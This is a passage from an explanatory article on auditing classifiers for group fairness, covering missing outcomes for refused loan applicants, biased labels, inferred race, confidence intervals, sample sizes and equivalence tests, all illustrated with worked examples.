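| Approved, repaid | 660 | 390 |
| Approved, defaulted | 140 | 110 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 200 | 500 |

Precision depends only on the first two rows, so it is still 82.5% in A and 78.0% in B. Recall also depends on how many refused applicants would have repaid. Group A has 200 refused applicants, so its recall could be anywhere from 76.7% (660/860), if all of them would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. Group B has 500, so its recall could be anywhere from 43.8% (390/890) to 100%. The true gap is 19.4 points in A's favor, but these counts are consistent with any gap from 56.2 points in A's favor to 23.3 points in B's.

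The missing outcomes also leave accuracy uncertain, between 66% and 86% in A and between 39% and 89% in B. The false-positive rate is at least 41.2% in A and 18.0% in B, and could be 100% in either. Within each group, a single unknown number determines recall, accuracy and the false-positive rate, so an auditor can't choose their values separately. If group A's recall is 76.7%, for example, its false-positive rate must be 100%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise applies the same assumption about the missing outcomes to both sides when comparing an algorithm's errors with the best that other algorithms could achieve.

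### Testing only on approved applicants

If an auditor leaves out the refused applicants, everyone who remains was approved, so recall is 100% in both groups and the recall gap is zero however the lender behaves. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. They also show that equal accuracy among approved people, which is the same as equal precision, doesn't guarantee equal accuracy among all applicants.

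The mistake is harder to spot when a lender tests a new model on its past borrowers. Suppose it considers raising its approval threshold to 0.8. Among past borrowers who repaid, the new rule would approve 68.2% in group A and 46.2% in group B, a gap of 22.0 points. Among all good payers, including those the lender refused in the past, it would approve 62.5% in group A and 33.3% in group B, a gap of 29.2 points.

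Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warn in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that fairness measures are especially likely to mislead when the people in the test data differ from those the model will be used on. Measures of overall performance can also mislead. In a simulation from *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), a test on approved applicants predicted that about 1% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but the true figure was 21%.

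### Estimating the missing outcomes

Recall equals precision times the selection rate, divided by the base rate. An auditor can calculate precision and the selection rate from the lender's records, but not the base rate. Learning or assuming something about the base rate therefore narrows the range for recall. The table shows how much several assumptions would narrow it.

| What the auditor assumes or learns | Recall, A | Recall, B |
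|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7–100% | 43.8–100% |
| Refused applicants would repay no more often than approved ones | 80.0–100% | 50.0–100% |
| The same, and at least 20% of refused applicants would repay | 80.0–94.3% | 50.0–79.6% |
| Results from a more lenient branch | 83.5–95.7% | 52.0–86.7% |
| Refused applicants would repay as often as their scores predict | 91.7% | 72.2% |
| Nobody who scores below 0.6 would repay | 100% | 100% |

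The last two rows are forms of reject inference, which estimates refused applicants' outcomes from those of approved applicants. One common version gives extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. As *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out, this assumes that default risk doesn't depend on whether the lender approved the loan. The assumption can fail if staff use information that the model lacks. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of employees who turn down applicants with a court judgment against them, even when the model recommends approval.

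Reweighting also needs some approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. The imaginary lender has none, because it refuses everyone who scores 0.3. An auditor could instead use the model's own predictions for these people, which gives the correct recall here because the scores are exactly right, but whether the scores are right is usually what the auditor wants to find out. A cruder method is to label every refused applicant who scores below a cutoff as a defaulter. With a cutoff of 0.6, this assumes that all the refusals were correct, so recall would be 100% for both groups and the lender would pass the audit.

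Even an error that is the same in both groups can distort the gap. Suppose the auditor's model predicts that 10% of refused applicants in each group would repay, when the true figure is 30%. Recall would appear to be 97.1% in A and 88.6% in B, and the gap would shrink from 19.4 points to 8.4. The error matters more in group B because the lender refuses more of its members. Valdrighi and colleagues derive the general formula:

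measured recall = true recall × (1 − r × e / q)

Here r is the group's refusal rate, e is the average amount by which the model overestimates refused applicants' chance of repaying, and q is the group's base rate after the auditor fills in the missing outcomes. For group B, r is 0.5, e is −0.2 and q is 0.44, so the audit measures a true recall of 72.2% as 88.6%. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to reduce the measured gap may exploit these errors and leave the true gap unchanged.

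Some statisticians try to correct for information that the lender used but didn't record. They look for a "shadow variable", a characteristic that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on the decision to approve. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyzed a 2013 study, co-written by Bücker, that had applied this method to a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 loan applications. The 2013 study used the number of months applicants had lived at their current address as the shadow variable, because it had the least significant effect on acceptance.

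Bücker now concludes that the data contained no usable shadow variable. A lender that selects people by predicted repayment will use any characteristic that predicts repayment, so no characteristic is likely to meet both conditions for a shadow variable. Bücker also reports a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that when lenders repeatedly retrain their models, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall falls sharply.

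### Collecting the missing outcomes

A lender can learn how refused applicants would behave by approving a random sample of them. This requires much weaker assumptions than reject inference, mainly that the sample is random and that these borrowers get the usual terms. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applicants at random, and Kozodoi and colleagues used the results to test their methods. Of the randomly approved loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those Monedo had approved in the normal way.

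We can also roughly estimate recall from these figures. Monedo had historically approved 20–40% of applicants. If the random sample represents the people who usually apply, 34% of them would repay, and Monedo's recall was between 36% and 72%. A lender that drew such a sample from each group could estimate the recall gap in the same way.

A model's AUC measured on normally approved applicants differed by about 0.12 from its AUC on the random sample. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced this error to 0.01 by repeatedly drawing possible outcomes for the refused applicants, based on their existing scores, and averaging the results. This suggests that even imperfect scores can greatly improve an estimate of overall performance. The study didn't compare protected groups, so it doesn't show that this method would correctly estimate the gap between them.

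If the imaginary lender approved 100 of group B's refused applicants at random, about 70 would default, and the lender would lose 75 units of profit, a ninth of its total. Lowering the threshold for a while, as DiCiccio and colleagues suggest, costs less if the change is small, but it shows only whether people just below the usual threshold repay. Neither method covers people who never apply. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) discusses whether an auditor of a hiring system should consider the people who applied to that company or everyone who applies for similar jobs. The choice matters if people avoid employers they expect to reject them.

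Differences between decision makers can provide some of the same information without an experiment. Suppose the lender sends a random share of its applications to a more lenient branch, which approves 90% of group A and 70% of group B. Out of every 1,000 applicants in each group, 690 in A and 450 in B get a loan there and repay it. Because the assignment is random, each group's other applicants must include about the same share of good payers as those sent to the branch. Group A therefore has between 690 and 790 good payers per 1,000, and group B between 450 and 750. Dividing the lender's 660 and 390 true positives by these numbers gives the ranges for recall in the table. The ranges overlap only between 83.5% and 86.7%, so they almost establish that recall is higher for group A.

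This reasoning requires random assignment and assumes that the branch itself doesn't affect repayment, for example by offering easier terms. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) describes research that extrapolates to a decision maker who approves everyone. In the lending example, a straight line through the two branches' results gives the correct totals of 720 good payers in A and 540 in B. The line is accurate because all the refused applicants have the same 0.3 chance of repaying. If applicants became riskier further down a lender's list, the line would overestimate the number of good payers and make recall look too low.

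An auditor can also look at how refused applicants handled credit elsewhere, as Blattner and Nelson did with mortgage applicants. This assumes that a person who repaid another lender would have repaid this one, but the other loan may be smaller or carry a higher interest rate. People whom every lender refused have no outcome. Credit bureaus may sell this information, but *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* notes that some lenders can't realistically obtain it.

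### How wrong an assumption would have to be

An auditor who can't collect more data can still calculate how far the missing outcomes would have to differ from the observed ones to change the conclusion. Suppose, as a modest starting assumption, that refused applicants would repay no more often than approved ones. Each group's recall is then at least its selection rate, which is 80% in A and 50% in B. A therefore has the higher recall if B's recall is below 80%, which happens if at least 19.5% of B's refused applicants would have repaid. People who disagree about the gap can then argue about whether that figure is plausible.

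Rambachan and colleagues developed a general version of this approach and applied it to 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan. In the other cases, the bank refused or the applicant turned down the offer. Among people who got loans, the model's mean squared error, the average squared difference between its predictions and what happened, was 24% higher for those with below-median incomes. Rambachan and colleagues then allowed for the possibility that people without loans were more likely to default than borrowers with the same recorded features. As long as people without loans were less than 1.69 times as likely to default, the model was certain to have a larger error for the lower-income group.

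The AUC comparison became inconclusive much sooner. Among borrowers, AUC was 0.616 for the lower-income group and 0.603 for the higher-income group. If people without loans could be up to 1.25 times as likely to default, the possible ranges were 0.581–0.654 and 0.567–0.653, so either group could have had the higher AUC. An auditor therefore needs to test each metric separately.

### Whether a fair result holds for everyone

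Scores that are calibrated among approved applicants may be miscalibrated for applicants as a whole. Pfohl and colleagues worked out when the best possible model for the people in the records keeps its fairness properties in the full population, which depends on what determines who gets into the records.

- If it depends only on the features, group membership or both, a model that uses all this information remains calibrated for each group.
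- If it depends only on the outcome, the scores are generally wrong. But if the model uses group membership, people with the same score still have the same chance of a positive outcome in both groups.
- If it depends on both the outcome and group membership, there is no guarantee of calibration, equal outcomes at the same score or equal error rates.

The last case could arise in lending if loan officers interviewed only group B's applicants and learned something about their ability to repay that wasn't in the files. Pfohl and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which the records included half of one group's positives, a quarter of the other's, and 80% of the negatives in both. Among recorded people whose true chance of a positive outcome was 50%, 38.5% of the first group and 23.8% of the second would be positive. A model that fitted these records perfectly would underestimate the chance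 of a positive outcome in both groups, but by more in the second, and checking it against the same records would not reveal the error.

Even in the first case, calibration may carry over while recall and accuracy change, because they depend on the mix of people.

### Biased labels

Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. A missed payment is a fairly objective fact, but a performance rating is a manager's opinion. If managers underrate women, a hiring model trained on their ratings will repeat the error.

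Suppose 600 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 women can do a job well. Managers give good ratings to all 600 capable men but only 400 of the 600 capable women, and poor ratings to everyone else. A model trained on these ratings advances 90% of the people with good ratings and 10% of those with poor ones, whatever their sex or true ability.

| | Men, judged by ratings | Women, judged by ratings | Men, judged by ability | Women, judged by ability |
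|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 63.3% |
| False-positive rate | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 74.0% |
| Precision | 93.1% | 85.7% | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Selection rate | 58.0% | 42.0% | 58.0% | 42.0% |

The model rejects 220 of the 600 capable women and only 60 of the 600 capable men, but an auditor who used the ratings would find no gap in recall, the false-positive rate or accuracy. Precision would also be misleading, because the ratings make the women who advance look worse than they are. Someone using the outcome test might conclude that the employer had favored women.

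The selection rate doesn't depend on the ratings, so the auditor can see the 16-point difference. But the employer could attribute it to the men's better ratings, and the auditor would need other evidence to show that the ratings were wrong.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found such evidence in American health care. The study examined a commercial tool that health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The tool predicted each patient's medical costs as a proxy for their need for care. The study compared the tool's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

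The tool looked fair when judged by cost but not when judged by health. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but at the 97th percentile, above which patients qualified for the program automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they had worse access to care, so their costs understated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the tool's developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%.

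An auditor can find this kind of bias only with a second measure that doesn't share the first one's faults. For a hiring model, that might be a work sample graded by people who don't know the candidate's sex.

### Unknown group membership

Many organizations don't know which groups people belong to. Self-reports are the best source on race, but Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, note that these data are often incomplete and that the missing answers are not random. Suppose 60 of the 150 good payers the lender refused in group B had left the question about race blank, and all other applicants had answered it. Without those 60, group B's recall would appear to be 81.3%, and the gap would shrink from 19.4 percentage points to 10.4.

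When race isn't recorded, auditors often infer it. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) starts with US Census data on the racial makeup of people with a given surname, then updates it using the racial makeup of the person's neighborhood. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a particular neighborhood. Someone with that surname who lives there has a 75% chance of being Black. BISG produces probabilities for six groups, and a newer version also uses first names.

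Its AUC for telling members of a group from everyone else is between 0.93 and 0.95 for Black, white, Hispanic, and Asian American or Pacific Islander people, but only 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. An audit that uses it is therefore least reliable for some of the smallest groups.

Auditors usually use the probabilities as weights, so a person with a 75% chance of being Black counts with a weight of 0.75 in the figures for Black people. This weighting can make a gap between groups look much smaller than it is. Suppose the lender's applicants live in two neighborhoods. The north has 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, the south has 200 from A and 800 from B, and each group has the same mix of outcomes in both neighborhoods. An auditor who knows only the addresses would give each northerner a weight of 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B.

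| | Group A | Group B | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True false-negative rate | 8.3% | 27.8% | 19.4 |
| Using probabilities as weights | 13.4% | 20.3% | 6.9 |
| Assigning everyone to the likelier group | 11.4% | 22.9% | 11.5 |

Wastvedt and colleagues generally prefer probabilities because assigning each person to one group throws away information, but here assignment comes closer to the true gap. If outcomes instead depended only on the neighborhood and not on group membership within it, the probability-weighted figures would be exactly right.

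Wastvedt and colleagues prove that the error in a weighted false-negative rate depends on how wrong the group probabilities are, on average, among false negatives and among true positives. In the example, weighting gives group A 88.8 false negatives instead of 60, and 573.6 true positives instead of 660. Both errors raise its false-negative rate. An auditor who knew the size of these errors could correct the rate to 8.3%, but measuring them would require knowing who belongs to group A.

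They therefore suggest a sensitivity analysis. The auditor chooses a plausible range for each of the two average errors, calculates the corrected rate for the most extreme combinations, and reports the resulting range. The calculation also requires the group's share of all positives, which outside research may provide. If the gap persists across the whole reported range, errors of that size in the inferred groups can't explain it.

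The paper also gives a limit on the error without requiring the auditor to guess the two averages. It assumes that the weights' total error among false negatives is no larger than their total error among all positives, which is true in the lending example. The limit is 9.1 points for group A and 12.8 for group B. Group A's true rate could then be anywhere from 4.3% to 22.5%, and group B's from 7.5% to 33.1%, so the auditor can't tell which is higher. The limit is tighter when the inferred size of each group is close to its true size. For precision, Wastvedt and colleagues found it too loose to be useful.

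They tried the sensitivity analysis on a model that uses Medicare records to predict which older women have osteoporosis. They dropped two of the six racial and ethnic groups because they couldn't find reliable disease rates for them. Some differences in false-positive rates among the other four persisted even when they assumed large errors in the inferred groups, as long as these errors were unrelated to the model's errors. When they assumed a 20% error in the group proportions and a perfect correlation between the two kinds of error, the ranges of possible false-positive rates for all four groups overlapped.

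Wastvedt and colleagues consider such a correlation unlikely for osteoporosis, because there is little reason to think the disease is linked to having an unusual surname for one's group. Assuming no correlation is harder to defend in lending, because a neighborhood's wealth can affect both the group that BISG infers for an applicant and the applicant's chance of repaying.

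## How large must a group be before its gap can be told from chance?

Chance can produce a gap even when an auditor knows every applicant's group and true outcome. Suppose the auditor has these records for 100 applicants drawn at random from group B. About 54 of them would repay, and recall depends only on those 54. Precision depends on the 50 or so whom the lender approved. If the base rate were 20% instead of 54%, recall would depend on only about 20 people.

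Another sample of 100 would contain different people and give different percentages, even if the lender's rule stayed the same. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that includes the true rate in about 95% of samples. The table gives intervals for a sample with the same proportions as group B as a whole.

| Group B, 100 applicants | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
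|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 39 of 54 | 72% | 59–82% |
| Precision | 39 of 50 | 78% | 65–87% |
| False-positive rate | 11 of 46 | 24% | 14–38% |
| Accuracy | 74 of 100 | 74% | 65–82% |
| Selection rate | 50 of 100 | 50% | 40–60% |

With records for 1,000 applicants from group B, the interval for recall would run from 68% to 76%. A sample ten times as large gives an interval about a third as wide, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

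An auditor who only wants to know how the lender treated those 1,000 people doesn't need an interval, since their recall of 72.2% is a fact about them. Intervals are for claims about a wider population, such as everyone who might apply next year. Singh and colleagues advise auditors to define that population before deciding how many people to sample. An interval accounts only for chance in sampling, not for errors from wrong labels, an unrepresentative sample or repeated records from the same people.

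### The Wilson interval

The intervals in the table use a formula that the statistician E. B. Wilson introduced in 1927. If x people out of n have some result, and p̂ = x/n, the interval is

**(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 39 of 54, the center is (0.722 + 0.036)/1.071 = 0.707 and the margin is 1.96 × 0.0636/1.071 = 0.116. The interval therefore runs from 59.1% to 82.4%.

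The interval's center, 70.7%, is below the observed 72.2% because the formula pulls the estimate toward 50%. The pull is stronger in small samples. If the auditor had found only 12 good payers and the lender had approved 9 of them, the observed recall would be 75%, but the interval would be centered on 69% and run from 47% to 91%. The auditor wouldn't be able to tell whether the lender turns away one good payer in ten or half of them.

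The more familiar textbook formula, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It fails badly when errors are rare. If the lender refuses none of 10 good payers, the observed false-negative rate p̂ is zero, so p̂(1 − p̂) is also zero and the interval has no width. This wrongly implies that 10 approvals are enough to be certain the lender never refuses a good payer.

An exact calculation instead gives a 95% interval that extends up to 31%. If the true false-negative rate were 31%, the lender would still approve all ten good payers about 2.5% of the time, since 0.69^10 is about 0.025. In general, when none of n good payers is refused, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which falls to 3.6% when n is 100.

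The Wald interval can also include impossible values. If the lender refused 1 of the 10, the Wald interval would run from −9% to 29%, and the Wilson interval from 2% to 40%. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the American standards agency, lists as an advantage of the Wilson method that its lower limit can't be negative.

A larger sample doesn't reliably make the Wald interval more accurate. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates how often a 95% Wald interval contains a true error rate of 0.5%. The answer is 94.5% of the time with 591 people, but only 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, which occur about 15% of the time. The interval from such a sample extends just past 0.5% with 591 people but ends just below it with 592.

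For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian interval. They consider the exact interval "wastefully conservative" for most purposes. It captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is often much wider than it needs to be.

### An interval for the gap

A gap is uncertain because the rates in both groups are uncertain. The Wald version for a gap between rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people, is

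gap ± z × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, found that this interval generally captures the true difference too rarely until each group has about 100 people. For recall, that means 100 good payers, not 100 applicants. One of the better methods they describe, Newcombe's, combines the Wilson limits for the two groups. If those limits are l₁ and u₁ for the first group and l₂ and u₂ for the second, then

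lower limit = gap − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper limit = gap + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

Suppose the auditor samples 100 applicants from each of the lender's groups, in the usual proportions. Recall is 66 of 72 in group A, with Wilson limits of 83.0% and 96.1%, and 39 of 54 in group B, with limits of 59.1% and 82.4%. The gap is 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.1 to 33.3. The auditor can rule out chance alone, but still doesn't know whether the gap is modest or very large. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the interval would run from 15.2 to 23.8 points.

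The lender's precision gap is much harder to establish from the same audit. Even with 1,000 applicants from each group, the interval for the 4.5-point gap runs from 0.1 to 9.1 points.

Auditors who divide selection rates instead of subtracting them need a confidence interval for the ratio. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives one for large samples. If group B's selection rate is 62.5% of group A's, an interval of this type would run from about 49% to 76% with 100 applicants from each group, or from about 58% to 67% with 1,000 from each.

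Different tests can disagree when a result is borderline. Fagerland and colleagues discuss a trial in which 7 of 34 children in cardiac arrest survived for 24 hours after a standard dose of epinephrine, compared with 1 of 34 after a high dose. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal, and researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For this trial, one common test gave a p-value of 0.054, and a better one gave 0.028. An auditor who tried both tests could therefore report whichever result they preferred, which is a good reason to choose the test before looking at the data.

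### When the intervals overlap

Readers often compare two groups by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. If the intervals don't overlap, the groups differ significantly, but an overlap doesn't show that the groups are equal.

Suppose recall is 80% in one group and 73% in another, each measured on 400 positives. The Wilson intervals for the two groups overlap (75.8–83.6% and 68.4–77.1%), but the interval for the 7-point gap runs from 1.1 to 12.8 points, which excludes zero, and the gap's p-value is about 0.02.

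Checking whether the separate intervals overlap is misleading because it amounts to adding two margins. The lower margin of the first is 4.2 points and the upper margin of the second is 4.1, and the intervals overlap because the 7-point gap is smaller than the total of 8.3. But chance rarely creates a false gap of 8.3 points, because both samples would have to be far off in opposite directions. Newcombe's method therefore takes the square root of the sum of the squared margins, which is 5.9 points. The gap is larger than that, so its interval excludes zero.

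*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule of thumb for comparing averages from two independent groups. The p-value is about 0.01 if the two 95% confidence intervals just touch, and about 0.05 if they overlap by about half the distance from an estimate to the end of its interval. Calculating the interval for the gap itself is safer.

### How many people an audit needs

An auditor can work out in advance how many people to sample. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that if a gap of a given size exists, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting it. When the groups are the same size, the formula of Singh and colleagues becomes

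**people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (expected gap − tolerated gap)²**

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The tolerated gap is the largest gap the auditor will accept, and it can be zero. Each σ² measures how much a metric varies from person to person in a group.

| Metric | σ² |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | selection rate × (1 − selection rate) |
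| Accuracy | accuracy × (1 − accuracy) |
| Recall | recall × (1 − recall) / base rate |
| False-positive rate | FPR × (1 − FPR) / (1 − base rate) |
| Precision | precision × (1 − precision) / selection rate |

The divisions account for the people a metric leaves out. The precision entry in Singh and colleagues' table has a misprint. It repeats the recall term, recall × (1 − recall), instead of giving precision × (1 − precision).

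Suppose the auditor wants to detect a gap between 90% recall in one group and 80% in the other. Recall counts only positives, and the variances are 0.09 and 0.16, so the auditor needs 7.85 × 0.25/0.01, or about 197 positives in each group. At a base rate of 20%, that requires about 985 people per group. Detecting a gap between 90% and 85% would require about 683 positives in each group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample.

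The same formula gives the number of applicants needed to detect each of the imaginary lender's gaps.

| Metric | Lender's gap, in points | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30.0 | 36 |
| Recall | 19.4 | 100 |
| False-positive rate | 26.1 | 149 |
| Accuracy | 6.0 | 769 |
| Precision | 4.5 | 2,030 |

The smaller numbers are rough because the formula relies on a large-sample approximation. The false-positive gap is larger than the recall gap but takes more applicants to detect, partly because only 28% of group A would default.

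If the true precision gap is 4.5 points, an audit with 1,000 applicants from each group would find a significant gap only about half the time. Only estimates above about 4.5 points would be significant, so the significant estimates would exaggerate the gap, averaging about 6.3 points. When an audit with low power reports a striking gap, a larger study will therefore probably find a smaller one.

Singh and colleagues show that an auditor needs the fewest people overall by sampling each group in proportion to its σ. For the lender's recall gap, that means about 63 applicants from group A and 119 from group B, or 182 in total, compared with 200 if the groups are sampled equally.

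The best allocation reduces the required sample by much more when the alternative is a simple random sample from a population in which one group is rare. Singh and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes from American census data in which about 7% of the people were Black. Detecting a gap of about 9 points in selection rates between Black and white people would take 855 people with the best allocation, but more than 3,000 with random sampling. Detecting the 11-point recall gap would take 1,379 people with the best allocation. The share of people predicted to have a low income who really had one differed by only 0.3 points between the groups, and detecting that gap would take 846,671 people.

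These calculations require a guess at each group's rates. Singh and colleagues suggest basing it on the model's training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study. If the pilot's results determine how much more data the auditor collects, the final estimate can be biased, but Singh and colleagues cite a way of pooling the pilot data with the later data that avoids this.

### Groups too small to show anything

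Some groups are so small that no disparity, however extreme, could be statistically significant. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the minimum group size for detecting a disparity in selection rates. If a lender refuses 90% of all applicants, their test can show that the lender disadvantages a group only if the group has at least 35 members. With exactly 35, the lender must have refused all of them.

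If each of 35 people had the same 90% chance of refusal as everyone else, the lender would refuse all of them about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵). A two-sided test at the 5% level allows a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each direction, so 35 is about the smallest group in which refusing everyone would be statistically significant. With 20 people, the lender would refuse everyone 12% of the time by chance, which is too often to be significant.

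Fewer refusals are enough to detect a disadvantage when the overall refusal rate is lower. In a group of 10, the test detects a disadvantage at 9 refusals if the lender's overall refusal rate is 50%, and at 6 if it is 30%.

Recall requires larger groups because it is calculated only from people who are truly positive. If an employer's screen rejected 90% of suitable candidates overall, the limit would be 35 suitable candidates, or about 175 applicants if 20% of applicants are suitable. Ferrara and colleagues' method produced wider intervals for recall than for selection rates.

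Their method uses different tests for large and small groups. It sorts people into four cells by group membership and whether they got the favorable decision. If every cell has at least 30 people, it uses a Wald test of the gap between the group and everyone else. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian test, which starts by treating every possible division of people among the four cells as equally likely, then updates on the actual counts. The test draws many divisions from the updated distribution, calculates the gap in each, and takes the middle 95% of those gaps as its interval. If the interval excludes zero, the gap counts as a violation.

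An example from census data shows why the switch matters. One group contained two people, girls under 18 whose recorded race was "Other". The Wald interval put their rate of favorable predictions 19.2 to 20.4 points below everyone else's, a range far too narrow for a group of two. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, gave the same range. The Bayesian interval was much wider, from 19 points below everyone else's rate to 49 points above it.

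Across all groups and 20 random splits of the census data, the method reported 1,097 violations. When Ferrara and colleagues lowered the cutoff from 30 people per cell to one, so that the method used the Wald test for nearly every group, it reported 1,159. Most of the results therefore didn't depend on the choice of test, but the additional violations came from groups too small for the Wald test to be reliable.

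The Bayesian test isn't perfectly calibrated in tiny groups either. If the overall refusal rate is 30%, a lender that treats a group of 10 like everyone else will still refuse 6 or more of its members 4.7% of the time. That is nearly twice the 2.5% that a 5% test should allow in that direction. An auditor who needs a strict limit on false alarms could use an exact test, which would require 7 refusals.

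### Noise taken for bias, and silence taken for fairness

A large gap in a small sample is weak evidence of bias. Suppose a lender approves 80% of good payers in each of two groups, and an auditor checks 12 good payers from each. In about 44% of such audits, the observed recall figures will differ by about 17 points or more, so an auditor who reports any gap above 10 points would flag this lender in nearly half of audits.

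Ferrara and colleagues found this kind of instability when they repeatedly split the COMPAS data into training and test sets. For one small group defined by several protected categories, a fixed 10-point limit indicated unfairness in roughly half of the 20 splits. Their own test found no significant violation in any split.

The opposite mistake is to read "no significant gap" as "no gap". If an auditor sampled 25 applicants from each of the imaginary lender's groups, the audit would miss the real 19.4-point recall gap about 70% of the time. A lender could exploit this by commissioning a small audit and advertising the result. The interval would reveal the problem, because it would include both zero and gaps of 30 points or more.

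*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) similarly criticizes audits that compare a single estimate with a fixed limit, because they lead to false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones. In the census data, for example, the earlier paper found a large group whose gap was below 10 points but clearly not due to chance. A significance test can't show whether such a gap matters.

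### Tolerances and equivalence tests

With enough data, almost any gap becomes statistically significant. Suppose a lender's model has a recall of 90.0% for good payers in one group and 89.8% in another, each measured on a million good payers. The p-value is about 0.000003, and the confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. Chance is a very poor explanation for this gap, but few people would think the lender had to redesign its model because it misses two more good payers per thousand in one group.

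Exact equality is also an unrealistic standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that even the best policy almost always has unequal selection and false-positive rates. Since the true gap is nearly always different from zero, whether a test detects it depends mostly on the sample size.

The remedy is to state a tolerance, the largest gap the auditor will accept, and test whether the true gap exceeds it. Singh and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance on the unfairness that existed before the model, such as the gap under a hospital's previous standard of care. The 2018 paper on disparate impact similarly tests ratios against a stated level instead of exact equality, and the four-fifths rule in American employment practice is one such tolerance. Testing against a tolerance requires more data. To show that a true recall gap of 10 points exceeds a tolerance of 5, the auditor needs about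 785 positives in each group, instead of the 197 needed to show that it exceeds zero.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the gap exceeds the tolerance until the data show otherwise. The auditor checks whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance in both directions. The table applies a 5-point tolerance to several of the examples, using 95% intervals.

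| Audit | Gap | Interval | Is there a gap? | Is it within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's recall, 1,000 applicants per group | 19.4 | 15.2 to 23.8 | Yes | No |
| Lender's precision, 1,000 applicants per group | 4.5 | 0.1 to 9.1 | Yes | Unclear |
| Recall of 90.0% and 89.8%, a million positives per group | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Recall of 10 of 12 and 9 of 12 | 8.3 | −24.1 to 39.0 | Unclear | Unclear |

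An auditor who compared only the estimates with the tolerance would pass the lender on precision and fail the lender in the last row, although neither audit has enough data to support a verdict.

Showing that a classifier is fair usually takes more data than detecting a large gap. If recall is truly 90% in both groups, an auditor needs about 757 positives in each for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval for the gap will fall within 5 points of zero. At a base rate of 20%, that is nearly 3,800 people per group. A conventional equivalence test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval, which lowers the number needed to about 617 positives per group. PSI AIMS's *Confidence intervals for Proportions*, a guide by a group of pharmaceutical statisticians, cautions that some interval methods don't agree exactly with the corresponding test, so borderline results need care too.

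The burden of proof determines whether a lender benefits from a small sample. A lender gains by providing little data if a critic must show that the gap exceeds the tolerance, but has a reason to collect more if it must show that the gap is within the tolerance itself. Singh and colleagues consider the first arrangement suitable for external audits and suggest that internal auditors may prefer the second. A regulator might also want to put the burden on the lender, because the lender controls the records. But this would be hard on small lenders, which could fail the test just because too few people from a minority group apply.

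Even with a sensible tolerance, small technical changes can reverse a verdict when the interval around the gap contains the tolerance. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran the same trained models on the same records using different hardware and numerical settings, some of which also rounded the numbers stored in the models. One large language model failed an audit of employment predictions because the selection rates of men and women differed by 5.67 points, above the tolerance of 5. With a less precise number format, the gap was 4.17 points and the model passed. In tests of a smaller language model and two simpler types of model, changing the hardware or numerical settings reversed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose intervals contained the tolerance, but none of the other 43.

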